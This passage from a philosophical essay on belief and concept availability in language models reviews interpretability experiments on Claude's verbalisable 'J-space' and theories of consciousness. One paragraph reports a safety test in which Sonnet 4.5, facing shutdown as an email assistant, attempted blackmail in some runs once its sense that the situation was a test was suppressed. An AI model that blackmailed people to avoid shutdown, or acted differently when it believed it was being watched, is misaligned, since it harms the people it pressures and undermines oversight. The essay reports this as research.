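They repeated this with 50 questions that require two steps. Swapping the unspoken concept made the matching answer the most likely one in 54 per cent of trials with the smaller model Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept, such as the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which fits with the model using the animal to find the number. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8" and the swap changed the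 answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The J-space again had a larger effect than its size would suggest. The researchers built representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each one as before into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the part inside the J-space redirected 61 per cent of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the concept could not re-enter the J-space.

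In longer calculations, the steps appeared in order. When Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later on the scale of 100, and finally 49.

### One representation of France

The fourth property, flexible use, is the most important for the availability criterion. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment with four questions about France. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, making the same change for each question, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency.

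The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in the J-space in a way that the lens vectors for number words do not match.

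Anthropic's swap experiment is good evidence that several processes use the same format for a country, but weaker evidence that they receive this information from a common source. Anthropic concludes that all four questions draw on one shared representation, since editing one of several independent copies should have changed only one answer. But the researchers asked each question in a separate prompt and made the swap at every token over a band of layers, so if the model had four copies of FRANCE that all lay in the same direction, the swap would have changed them all. He and Wu's experiment was a stricter test for a common source, because they changed a single message that three modules received.

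The layers that process each token separately amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and Gurnee and colleagues identified the heads that copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. To test these heads, they planted a concept while the model read a question, told the model that a thought might have been planted, and asked what it was. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. Switching off the best copiers, which made up 1 per cent of the heads in the workspace layers, reduced this to 9 per cent, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. At least some uses of the J-space therefore depend on shared machinery.

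### Skills that bypass the J-space

The fifth property is selectivity, meaning that routine processing should not depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, followed by different tasks, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
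| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all tasks, so its presence did not indicate whether the model was using it.

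In a similar experiment, the model continued texts with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, but when the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

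During ordinary writing, the record of a line's length resembles one of Stich's subdoxastic states, because it guides only one activity. But the length may still be available to the model when it is missing from the lens. On the architectural reading, a concept is available if it can enter the workspace when it becomes relevant, and here a question was enough to bring the length in. The experiment does not show whether the question gave the model access to an existing record or caused it to count again. Stich faced the same difficulty with the enlarged pupils in Hess's photographs.

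### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's contents at once. At each token, they deleted the ten most active lens vectors over a range of layers, but kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to output next, to avoid directly blocking its answers. They tested the model on 14 kinds of task at three strengths of deletion, which differed in the number of layers covered.

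Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even at the greatest strength of the intervention, its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences were acceptable English, and finding answers in a passage. But its score on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, and its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.

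The results for factual recall are mixed. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space, and the multiple-choice scores support this. However, scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, fell below Haiku's. Recognising a fact among several options seems to be less impaired than recalling it. Models showed a similar difference when they answered questions that reversed the order in which they had learned a fact.

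The model relied much less on the J-space to solve school mathematics problems when it could write out its working. As with the questions that combined two stored facts, less may be available to the network alone than to the network together with its own text.

### The invited commentaries

Anthropic published three responses to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, a neurologist who worked on the workspace theory with him. They call the finding a landmark, accept that the J-space makes information globally available, and see early signs of self-monitoring.

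They did not think the first draft had shown "ignition", the pattern in the brain where a faint stimulus either fades or suddenly spreads to many regions, with little in between. In reply, Gurnee and colleagues blended the model's input for two countries in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activity shifted gradually with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

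Dehaene and Naccache were also surprised by the estimate of 25 active concepts, since people can keep only three or four items in working memory. The experiments with lists of words partly explain the difference, because many of the 25 concepts belong to a single idea. When the model had to keep a concept active while doing arithmetic, its performance fell, but only moderately. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the model's capacity is limited, but perhaps not in the same way as human capacity.

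Another of their suggestions led to an experiment on avoiding a word. The model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was asked to name either the country or a different one. Deleting "France" from the earlier workspace layers left the model able to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. So even when a model can name a concept without these layers, it may need them to use the concept in other ways.

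The remaining difference is that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas information passes through a language model's layers in one direction. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can imitate a limited number of loops and that the model can continue for longer by writing text and reading it back. Dehaene and Naccache accept that both points reduce the difference. This difference matters less for the availability criterion, because a concept can reach many processes without a loop.

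Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims that the phrase "global workspace" might express:

1. Some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
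3. The stream also has the architecture in the theory, with specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong and for the second suggestive but inconclusive. For example, they imagine that some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups hardly affect each other. The lens might still find both groups, because both make certain words more likely. The attention heads that copy lens vectors are some evidence against such a separation, but the published scores are averages, and individual heads might copy only fragments of the J-space.

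The third claim is undisputed. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found separate modules and do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

The second claim matters more for belief than the third. If a model could use SEPSIS only in one group of tasks and BED only in another, it could not combine them, even if each were widely used. Butlin and colleagues point out that the multi-step calculations are some evidence against such a division, since earlier contents affect later ones. But each calculation stays within one subject, so a better test would require the model to combine concepts from subjects that rarely occur together, as in Shea's example of a crab on skis.

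### Tests on other models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He is convinced that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and that the lens gives an approximate view of it, but he takes no firm position on whether this is a global workspace. Anthropic gave him an early draft, and he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, averaging over 25 texts instead of 1,000.

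Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about a concept worked moderately well. The experiment with an unspoken English word behind an answer in another language also succeeded. The workspace layers were less distinct and looked more like two or three overlapping bands.

The replication's results on reasoning were weaker. Swapping the unspoken step in a two-step question changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", in which case the model could add the two without taking two steps. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, though he thinks mistakes in the replication or a weaker model may be the reason. The replication therefore independently supports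 the findings about report and control, but gives very little support to those about reasoning. It did not cover the questions about France or the removal of the J-space.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images. They used one lens to read the part of the model that processes the image before any text is added, and another to read the part that combines the image with the question. If the picture shows a bicycle, researchers can use the first lens to look for "bicycle" in each small patch of the image, and the second to check whether a question about the bicycle's colour makes the colour more prominent in the model's processing.

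Huang and Wang found that the question affected which concepts were accessible, and that altering these concepts could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning. The pattern held across models of several sizes and families, though their internal organisation differed. In one model they followed through training, concepts became readable early on, but the model only later began to reliably bring forward the ones a question called for. This confirms that a concept can be readable from a model without the model being able to draw on it when needed.

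### Whether an available concept is a belief

The lens returns a list of words, so Tsvetkov's doubt about whether active concepts are joined into a proposition applies here too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them.

The list also does not show the model's attitude toward a concept. When the model copied the sentence about the painting while "orange" was active, it was not taking anything about oranges to be true. Concepts it was told to ignore also appeared on the list.

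The Spanish passage comes closer to a case of belief. After the swap, the model named the language, an author, a greeting and a currency just as it would if it took the passage to be in French. It kept writing in Spanish, but that is weak evidence against such a belief, since people don't consult a belief about which language they are speaking to form their next sentence. Its answer about the inserted sentence is harder to reconcile with the belief, because someone who thought the whole passage was in French would not say that the language switched at a French sentence. So after the swap, conflicting information guided different answers, as with the witness whose descriptions of the culprit depended on how the police asked. The answer about the inserted sentence also shows that a model can answer a direct question using information that bypasses the J-space.

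The clearest candidate for a judgement comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. As the model read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of its responses, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the vectors for about 30 such words, it wrote that the situation was a test in only 3 per cent of responses and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs.

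This is some evidence that the concept FAKE was part of a state that guided both what the model wrote and what it did, as a belief that the situation was fake would. However, Nanda points out that the deletion may have only stopped the model from writing words such as "test", and that the absence of those words from its written reasoning may have changed its behaviour. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the test with a model that has to act without writing any reasoning first. They would also need to check what the model applied FAKE to, since it could just as well have been the executive's emails as the whole situation.

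### Concepts without words

The lens can identify a concept only if a single token in the vocabulary stands for it. For example, "prompt injection", an attack in which someone hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest ways to build vectors for longer phrases, but these would not identify a concept that nobody has a phrase for.

The comparisons between the J-space and the remainder show that for concepts with names, such as countries and animals, the nameable part accounts for most of the effect on the model's reports and reasoning. They do not test whether a concept without a name could have a similar effect, so they do not rule out such concepts.

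There is some evidence that the lens misses things. Gurnee and colleagues compared its vectors with features that another method had found in the same model. In the earlier workspace layers, the features most closely aligned with the J-space influenced the next layer more strongly than the lens vectors did, which suggests that the model's own concepts only roughly match single tokens. What the lens can find also depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. In Qwen, for example, a single Chinese token can express a whole phrase, and after ambiguous sentences Nanda and colleagues often found tokens that mean "what does this mean". When they pushed the model's activity away from these tokens, it became worse at noticing puns. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it replied with the health benefits of eggs. The finding is preliminary, and the intervention may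 have impaired the model more generally, but a lens limited to English words would probably not have found these tokens.

The same limitation applies to images. Huang and Wang represent a concept with a set of tokens instead of one, and larger sets generally made their interventions more effective. But they still translate everything in the picture into the model's vocabulary, so their method might miss a shape that the model recognises but cannot name. We should therefore be more cautious about concluding that a concept is unavailable because the lens does not find it than about concluding that a concept is available because swapping it changes many answers.

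### Which kinds of availability the evidence supports

On the functional reading, the questions about France provide the best support, but they ask for familiar facts in a word or two. They do not show that a model could use the same representation to plan a journey or settle an argument. The swaps also succeeded just 40 to 53 per cent of the time, and we cannot yet tell how many of the failures are due to the model and how many to the method.

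The attention heads and the removal experiment support the architectural reading, though the evidence is clearer that many processes can read a common format than that a single store serves the whole model. Whether any of this amounts to consciousness is a separate question, and Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether there is anything it is like to be such a model. The reports of planted thoughts are relevant to self-access, which also requires that the model represent the thoughts as its own.

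These results all concern what is available within a language model, and a larger system containing one may still fail the criterion. In the hospital, the signal for bed 12 never reaches the language model, so any workspace in the model would contain no information from it. If engineers added the signal to the text the model reads, SEPSIS could enter the workspace as part of a judgement about this patient. But the rule that orders blood tests would still respond only to the number. Replacing "sepsis" with "influenza" inside the model might change what it told the nurse, but the rule would still order the tests.

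## Availability as consciousness

Suppose the hospital's engineers connect all the parts of the assistant. A single representation of the patient's sepsis now reaches the language model, the rule that orders tests and the program that schedules surgery, and each uses it sensibly. The assistant then does well on the functional and architectural readings. It may still fail on the consciousness reading, under which a concept is available to a system only if it can enter the system's conscious thought. Nobody knows whether the assistant has conscious thoughts.

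How much this adds depends on what "conscious" means. Block argues in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) that people use the word for several different things and draw bad conclusions as a result. He compares them to experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence who had one word for both heat and temperature. Of two heat sources, one came out hotter when they tested by melting paraffin, and the other when they tested by melting ice.

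### Two kinds of consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block admits that he cannot give a noncircular definition and can only point to examples.

He can define access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if, because someone is in that state, a representation of its content is

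1. ready for use as a premise in reasoning,
2. ready for the rational control of action, and
3. ready for the rational control of speech.

Meeting all three conditions is sufficient for a state to be access-conscious, but Block does not require the last one, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states.

If "conscious" means access-conscious, the consciousness reading largely restates the functional one. Block takes his condition about reasoning from Stich, and his conditions about action and speech are close to Evans's idea that beliefs serve many projects. He says a state is access-conscious because of what a representation of its content does in a system. He adds that access can come and go, and that control of action and speech must be rational, which excludes mere guessing. A system could meet these conditions without having any experiences, so when Dehaene and Naccache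 accepted that information in Claude's J-space is globally available, this left open whether Claude experiences anything.

So the consciousness reading adds a requirement only if it concerns phenomenal consciousness, and from here on "conscious" means phenomenally conscious.

### Blindsight and super-blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes an X or an O there and asks them to guess which, some of them usually guess correctly. This is called blindsight. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, although Block notes that such patients probably see shapes too poorly to pick out a glass.

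Many writers have concluded from blindsight that the function of experience is to let people use information in reasoning and action. Block thinks they move too quickly, because a patient with blindsight who is shown an X seems to lack experience of it but also lacks access to the information. The missing access may be enough to explain why he cannot use the information. Blindsight also doesn't help us choose between the functional and consciousness readings of the criterion, because both can explain why the patient doesn't believe that there is an X in front of him.

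Block therefore imagines a patient with "super-blindsight", who learns to prompt himself instead of waiting for an experimenter. The information that there is an X simply comes to him, like the solution to a problem he has been working on. The patient says he knows the X is there but doesn't see it. Block knows of no actual case.

This patient surely believes that there is an X, and he meets the criterion on the consciousness reading too. As Block points out, the patient's thought about the X is conscious, so the concept has entered his conscious thought, even though the state of his visual system that produces the thought is not conscious. *Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary on Block's paper, even denies that super-blindsight shows that the two kinds of consciousness can occur separately.

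A counterexample would have to be a believer with no conscious thoughts. Block thinks we can conceive of one, a robot "zombie" that performs the same computations as a person but has no experiences. The dispute is over whether a zombie would have beliefs, so anyone who denies that it would have them needs an argument.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle gave one in 1990. Declan Smithies quotes its conclusion in *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (2012): if we ascribe an unconscious state with content to a system, we imply that the state is "in principle accessible to consciousness". Searle called this the connection principle. We can set out his reasoning as follows:

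1. A state with content represents things in a particular way. Wanting water is different from wanting H₂O, even though water is H₂O.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons do not settle in which way a state represents something.
3. While a state is unconscious, such facts are the only facts about it.
4. So an unconscious state can have a particular content only because it could become conscious, or could cause a conscious thought with that content.

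If Searle is right, the hospital's sepsis signal is not really about sepsis unless it could become conscious. We could still describe it as if it were about sepsis, just as we might say that a plant wants more light.

The principle can account for the beliefs of people who are asleep. A woman in dreamless sleep has no conscious thoughts about Paris, but she could wake up and think that it is the capital of France. Blindsight is harder to account for, because brain damage seems to prevent the state that registers the X from becoming conscious. Searle can say that the state is still accessible in principle, since a similar state would be conscious in someone without the damage. But we can also imagine people who are conscious of every rule of grammar they apply. By the same reasoning, our own stored grammar would be accessible in principle, which is one of the things Searle wanted to exclude.

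The argument also depends on the claim that behaviour and neurons do not settle the content of a mental state. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only support for his principle is that he cannot think of anything else that would distinguish genuine content from ersatz content. An obvious alternative is causal role. Someone who wants water and has never heard of H₂O will pick up a glass of water but ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O". Her desire for water differs from a desire for H₂O in how it combines with her beliefs.

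Searle's defenders reply that causal facts always allow several interpretations. Smithies, who rejects the connection principle, concedes that nobody has yet shown how such facts could fix content completely. But experience may not fix it completely either. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, holds that all content ultimately depends on experience, but she admits that a conscious thought may contain very little of what we take it to mean. A philosopher who thinks that the mental supervenes on the physical (roughly, that there can be no mental difference without a physical one) may be conscious only of the word "supervenes", an image of one thing above another and a vague idea of dependence. Mendelovici thinks the rest comes from how the philosopher is disposed to spell the thought out.

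The strongest evidence against the principle comes from cognitive science, where many successful explanations attribute content to states that never become conscious. Smithies gives the example of an illusion in which people misperceive the size of a coin but still open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it. On one prominent explanation, a separate visual pathway controls the hand and represents the size correctly. The pathway's content cannot come from the person's experience of the coin, because that experience misrepresents the size. Searle could treat such descriptions as metaphors, but he would then have to explain why they predict the hand's movements so well.

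It seems better, then, to allow that states can have content without any connection to consciousness. One could still make the more modest claim that consciousness is necessary for belief.

### Beliefs as dispositions to conscious judgement

Smithies makes this claim. He thinks that a zombie could represent the world around it but could not believe anything, and his argument relies on a connection between consciousness and rationality:

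1. Beliefs play a rational role. They can justify other beliefs, and they can themselves be reasonable or unreasonable.
2. A state with content plays a rational role only if it is conscious, or if it is part of the state's nature that its content can become the content of a conscious state.
3. So every belief is either conscious or, by its nature, has a content that can become conscious in this way.

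Smithies holds that to believe that p is to be disposed to judge consciously that p when one considers whether p. He does not identify beliefs with experiences, since people keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep. His *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction* describes believing that p as feeling, or being disposed to feel, convinced that p.

Smithies holds that a belief is a disposition to produce one kind of effect, a conscious judgement. Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, calls such dispositions "one-track" because each shows itself in only one way. Evans, by contrast, refused to credit the rat with a belief because its state had only one effect. Smithies even accepts Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground who have beliefs about the weather but are incapable of any behaviour.

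Smithies supports the link between rationality and consciousness with two variations on Stich's example, in which a speaker stores a rule r and believes that if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. In the first, she is disposed to judge consciously that r but does not infer that Chomsky is mistaken. That seems irrational, which suggests that she believes r. In the second, she is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that r. Smithies thinks she ought not to infer this, and concludes that she does not believe r even though her mind uses it as a premise.

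These examples show at most that when a person's judgements and inferences conflict, her beliefs match her judgements. They don't show that the judgements have to be conscious. Suppose the hospital assistant affirms that the patient has sepsis whenever it considers the question, and also plans her treatment accordingly. Its judgements and inferences agree, so neither example gives a reason to deny that it believes this. Smithies also argues that a belief can justify other beliefs only if it justifies the believer in thinking that she has it, and he traces this to consciousness. But a system might keep track of its own states without experiencing anything, so this argument also needs a further step.

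Smithies applies similar reasoning to perception in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*. Patients with blindsight usually form no belief about what is in the blind area until they learn that their guesses are reliable. Their caution seems reasonable, but it would not be if the unconscious information already justified a belief. Smithies thinks a patient with super-blindsight would form beliefs, but unjustified ones. He compares this patient to a hospital patient who does not know that a surgeon has implanted a device in her brain that detects objects behind her head. She would correctly guess how many fingers a doctor was holding up there, but would have no reason to trust her guesses.

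Eric Thomson, who commented on the post, objected that people can be justified without knowing that they are. Smithies answered that, if so, patients who withheld belief would be ignoring good evidence, like a juror who refuses to accept proof of innocence. This reply is fair for people who have just discovered their ability, but less convincing for someone who has relied on super-blindsight successfully since childhood. Either way, unjustified beliefs are still beliefs, so super-blindsight bears more on which beliefs amount to knowledge than on which systems have beliefs.

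There are also people whose judgements seem to misrepresent what they believe. Smithies discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of an academic who judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but consistently votes against candidates with foreign degrees. She may have inconsistent beliefs and be disposed to judge differently in the pub. If she would never judge foreign degrees to be inferior, Smithies says, she does not believe that they are, and her fault is failing to act on what she believes. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues more generally that someone can believe that p without being disposed to judge that p.

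Mendelovici, who also starts from experience, questions Smithies's confidence that a sleeping person has beliefs. Whenever we check whether we believe something, we find a conscious judgement, but this does not show that anything was there before we checked. She compares this to a refrigerator light, which is on every time we open the door. She concludes that we do have such beliefs, but only because we ascribe their contents to ourselves.

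Perhaps the most serious difficulty is saying what consciousness explains. Raleigh, in *Book Symposium*, asks how experience could make a causal difference in a person's mind if her zombie twin has states with all the same causes and effects. Smithies cannot use experience to explain what she does, because the zombie does the same, but he can say that it explains why we may criticise her, and not the zombie, for being unreasonable. But if the zombie gave reasons, noticed its contradictions and corrected them, it is not obvious that criticising it would be wrong.

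### Superficialism and belief*

Eric Schwitzgebel also includes experience in belief, but he gives it a smaller role. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, his original statement of the view, lists some of the dispositions that go with believing that there is beer in the fridge, such as saying so, looking there when one wants a beer, offering one to a thirsty guest, drawing obvious conclusions, and feeling surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. Someone who has enough of these dispositions has the belief, as in the rule that Elga and Rayo based on his work. Someone who has only some of them may be an in-between case, where it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to say that she believes it.

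In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls this view superficialism. A superficialist holds that what a system believes depends only on facts near the surface, namely how it is disposed to behave, reason and feel. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who acts and reacts as extraverts do, whatever goes on in her brain. Superficialism is therefore opposed to the architectural reading.

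On Schwitzgebel's view, a system with all the right behaviour but no experiences would be an in-between believer at best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini objected that he had not shown that we can explain more by including experience in our account of belief. They also think we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while unsure whether they were conscious. In a more recent paper, Schwitzgebel gives a practical reason for including experience. When we ask what a friend believes about our new partner, we want to know what she privately thinks and feels as well as what she will say. This explains why we care about experience when we talk about people, but we might care about it just as much if the word "belief" didn't cover it.

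Schwitzgebel half accepts this, because he introduces another concept, "belief*", that leaves experience out. A language model believes* that p if it meets conditions like these well enough for the purpose at hand:

- It consistently says that p, or something equivalent, when someone asks.
- It often relies on p when p matters to another answer.
- It rarely denies p or claims not to know.
- It draws obvious conclusions from p together with its other beliefs*.
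- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against p.

He thought the models of early 2025 met such conditions for common knowledge, like the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the correct order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The example is old for the field, but it shows how belief* can fail without anyone raising the question of consciousness.

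Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk in practice. Suppose a robot nurse left some pills in a drawer yesterday and somebody has moved them since. At the usual time, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks who took the pills. We would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were there. He suggests that if enough people talk this way about enough robots, "belief" may come to mean what "belief*" means now.

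Chalmers took a similar approach in 1996, when he described a "pseudobelief" that resembles belief except that it does not involve consciousness. He thought it could explain most of what belief explains. His generalised attitudes have the same advantage, and he cites belief* as another way of avoiding the question of consciousness. He also wants researchers to investigate separately whether AI systems have genuine mental states. Smithies can accept all of this, provided that nobody calls the generalised attitudes beliefs.

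Rosa's approach is harder to reconcile with Smithies's. Rosa identifies ordinary uncertainty by its effects, so he can leave consciousness aside without inventing a new attitude. But Smithies holds that having a degree of belief is being disposed to feel a certain amount of confidence. On his view, a machine that hesitated whenever it should but felt nothing would not be uncertain.

### A model that may or may not be conscious

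Suppose the language model in the hospital can now read the sepsis signal. It tells the nurse that the patient probably has sepsis, recommends postponing her surgery and withdraws both statements when a doctor corrects the diagnosis. The positions differ as follows on what this amounts to:

| Position | If the model has conscious thoughts about sepsis | If it has no experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's connection principle | Its states can be about sepsis | Its states are not really about sepsis |
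| Smithies | It can believe that the patient has sepsis | It represents this but does not believe it |
| Schwitzgebel | It can fully believe it | It is an in-between case, but it believes* it |
| Chalmers's generalised attitudes | It has an attitude to the proposition | It has the same attitude |

Nobody knows which column applies, so under Searle's principle we can't even say whether the model represents the patient's condition. Under Smithies's view, we can say whether it does, but not whether it believes anything. In the meantime, engineers and nurses can use Schwitzgebel's and Chalmers's views to describe the model.

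The criterion is hard to apply under the consciousness reading because the methods that work for the other readings cannot establish whether a system is conscious. Researchers can change a representation and see which answers and actions change, but a conscious model and an unconscious one with the same mechanism would respond identically. Researchers also cannot rely on what a model writes about its experiences, since it learned to write from people who describe theirs. Schwitzgebel reports that most scientists and members of the public think AI systems are not yet conscious in any meaningful way, but he expects this consensus to break down. Any scientific test would depend on a theory of consciousness, so people who reject the theory could reasonably reject the result.

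Even a proof that the model was conscious would not be enough, because we would also need to know whether SEPSIS was among the concepts that entered its conscious thought. A person can be conscious without having any conscious thoughts about binocular disparity. We can usually ask people what they are thinking, because we already accept their reports as a fair guide to their thoughts.

We would also have to decide whose consciousness matters. On Tuesday, no model is running for the agent that includes Ana's file, so the agent presumably has no conscious thoughts. If the model that reads the file on Thursday has conscious thoughts, Smithies could perhaps say that the agent was disposed all along to judge that Mia is allergic to peanuts. Otherwise, the file was only ever a written sentence.

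## Availability as access to one's own states

On the self-access reading of the criterion, a concept is available to a system only if the system can represent or report, as its own, the states in which the concept occurs. Suppose the hospital's language model reads the sepsis signal and tells the nurse that the patient in bed 12 has sepsis. For the concept of sepsis to be available to it, the model must also be able to register that it believes this. A system might keep track of its own beliefs without experiencing anything, so we can test for this ability even if we cannot tell whether the system is conscious. Dehaene and his colleagues call a similar ability self-monitoring and distinguish it from global availability.

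### Four abilities

A girl who believes that there are biscuits in the tin may be able to do four things:

1. use the concepts BISCUIT and TIN, for example by going to the tin when she is hungry
2. say that there are biscuits in the tin
3. say that she believes there are biscuits in the tin
4. think of beliefs, her own or other people's, as states that can be true or false

Most people acquire all four, but they can occur separately:

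| | Uses the concepts in p | Says that p | Says it believes that p | Has the concept of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog looking for its ball | Perhaps | No | No | Probably not |
| A toddler | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet |
| A program that prints "I believe that" before every sentence | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | No |
| An adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The toddler is like those Stich mentions, who can assent to p but cannot say whether they believe it. The program, by contrast, produces the right words without having the concept of belief. The original criterion requires only the ability to assent to p. Donald Davidson and Sydney Shoemaker argued that a believer needs more.

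### Davidson on mistakes and surprise

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief. We can set out his reasoning as follows:

1. A believer must grasp that what she believes could be false.
2. To grasp this, she must distinguish between how things are and how she takes them to be.
3. Anyone who draws this distinction has the concept of belief.
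4. So every believer has the concept of belief.

He also thought that only creatures who interpret one another's speech could have this concept, and concluded that dogs and infants have no beliefs.

Davidson supported the argument with an example about surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties it and finds no coin. According to Davidson, the man can be surprised only if he notices the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and noticing this means having a belief about a belief. A creature that was merely startled would not be surprised in this sense.

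The first step is the weak point. A believer must be able to be wrong, but it doesn't follow that she must understand that she can be wrong. If a toddler opens the tin, finds it empty and tries the cupboard, a new belief has replaced her belief about the tin. This seems to require only that new information can replace old, not that a third state represents the first belief as a mistake.

Psychologists have also tested when children acquire the concept of belief. In an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where the chocolate is now. They seem not to understand that he has a false belief, yet they give this answer because they believe the chocolate is in the second cupboard. Some later studies measured where infants look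 and suggested that children grasp false belief earlier, but attempts to repeat these studies have had mixed results.

Rosa makes a similar point about uncertainty, citing the philosopher Peter Carruthers. An animal outside a cave can be uncertain whether there is a predator inside without believing that it doesn't know. It may be processing information only about the cave, not about itself.

Davidson could reply that we are describing these creatures in our own terms, and that if the toddler can't distinguish how things are from how she takes them to be, we have no right to credit her with a view that could be false. But her behaviour gives us some right to do so. She goes to the tin because she wants a biscuit, and she would go elsewhere if she had seen her father empty it. It seems better to explain this by a belief about the biscuits than to deny that she has beliefs until she can think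 about belief.

### Shoemaker on self-blindness

Shoemaker's argument, which he developed in the 1980s and 1990s, concerns people who already have the concept of belief. He asked whether a rational person could be "self-blind", meaning that she could learn what she believes only the way other people do, by observing what she says and does.

Such a person would understand what is wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." G. E. Moore had pointed out that this sentence is absurd to assert even though it could be true. She would therefore avoid it and learn to say "I believe that it is raining" whenever she was willing to say "It is raining." She would also see when telling others what she believes is useful, for example when they are planning something together. She would end up behaving just like someone who knows her own beliefs. Shoemaker concluded that we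 would have no reason to deny that she knows them, so a rational, self-blind person could not exist.

If he is right, a rational person who has a belief and the concept of belief thereby knows what she believes, without a separate act like seeing it with an inner eye. But the argument leaves out creatures without that concept, so it does not show that the toddler lacks beliefs. Its last step is also open to doubt, because a person who has learned to put "I believe that" in front of whatever she would assert may be following a rule about words, somewhat like the program in the table.

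### Answering by considering the world

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans observed that people ordinarily answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world rather than about their own minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things, such as armies and alliances, as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this procedure transparent because you look through the question about belief to the question about the world.

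A language model could learn the procedure from text, since people use "p" and "I believe that p" in the same circumstances. Suppose the hospital's model answers "yes" when the nurse asks whether the patient has sepsis, and "yes" again when she asks whether it believes this. Both answers could depend on the same information about the patient. The second would be true if the model had the belief, but it would add almost nothing to the first, and the model could give it without representing any of its own states. Such a report is therefore weak evidence that the model has access to those states.

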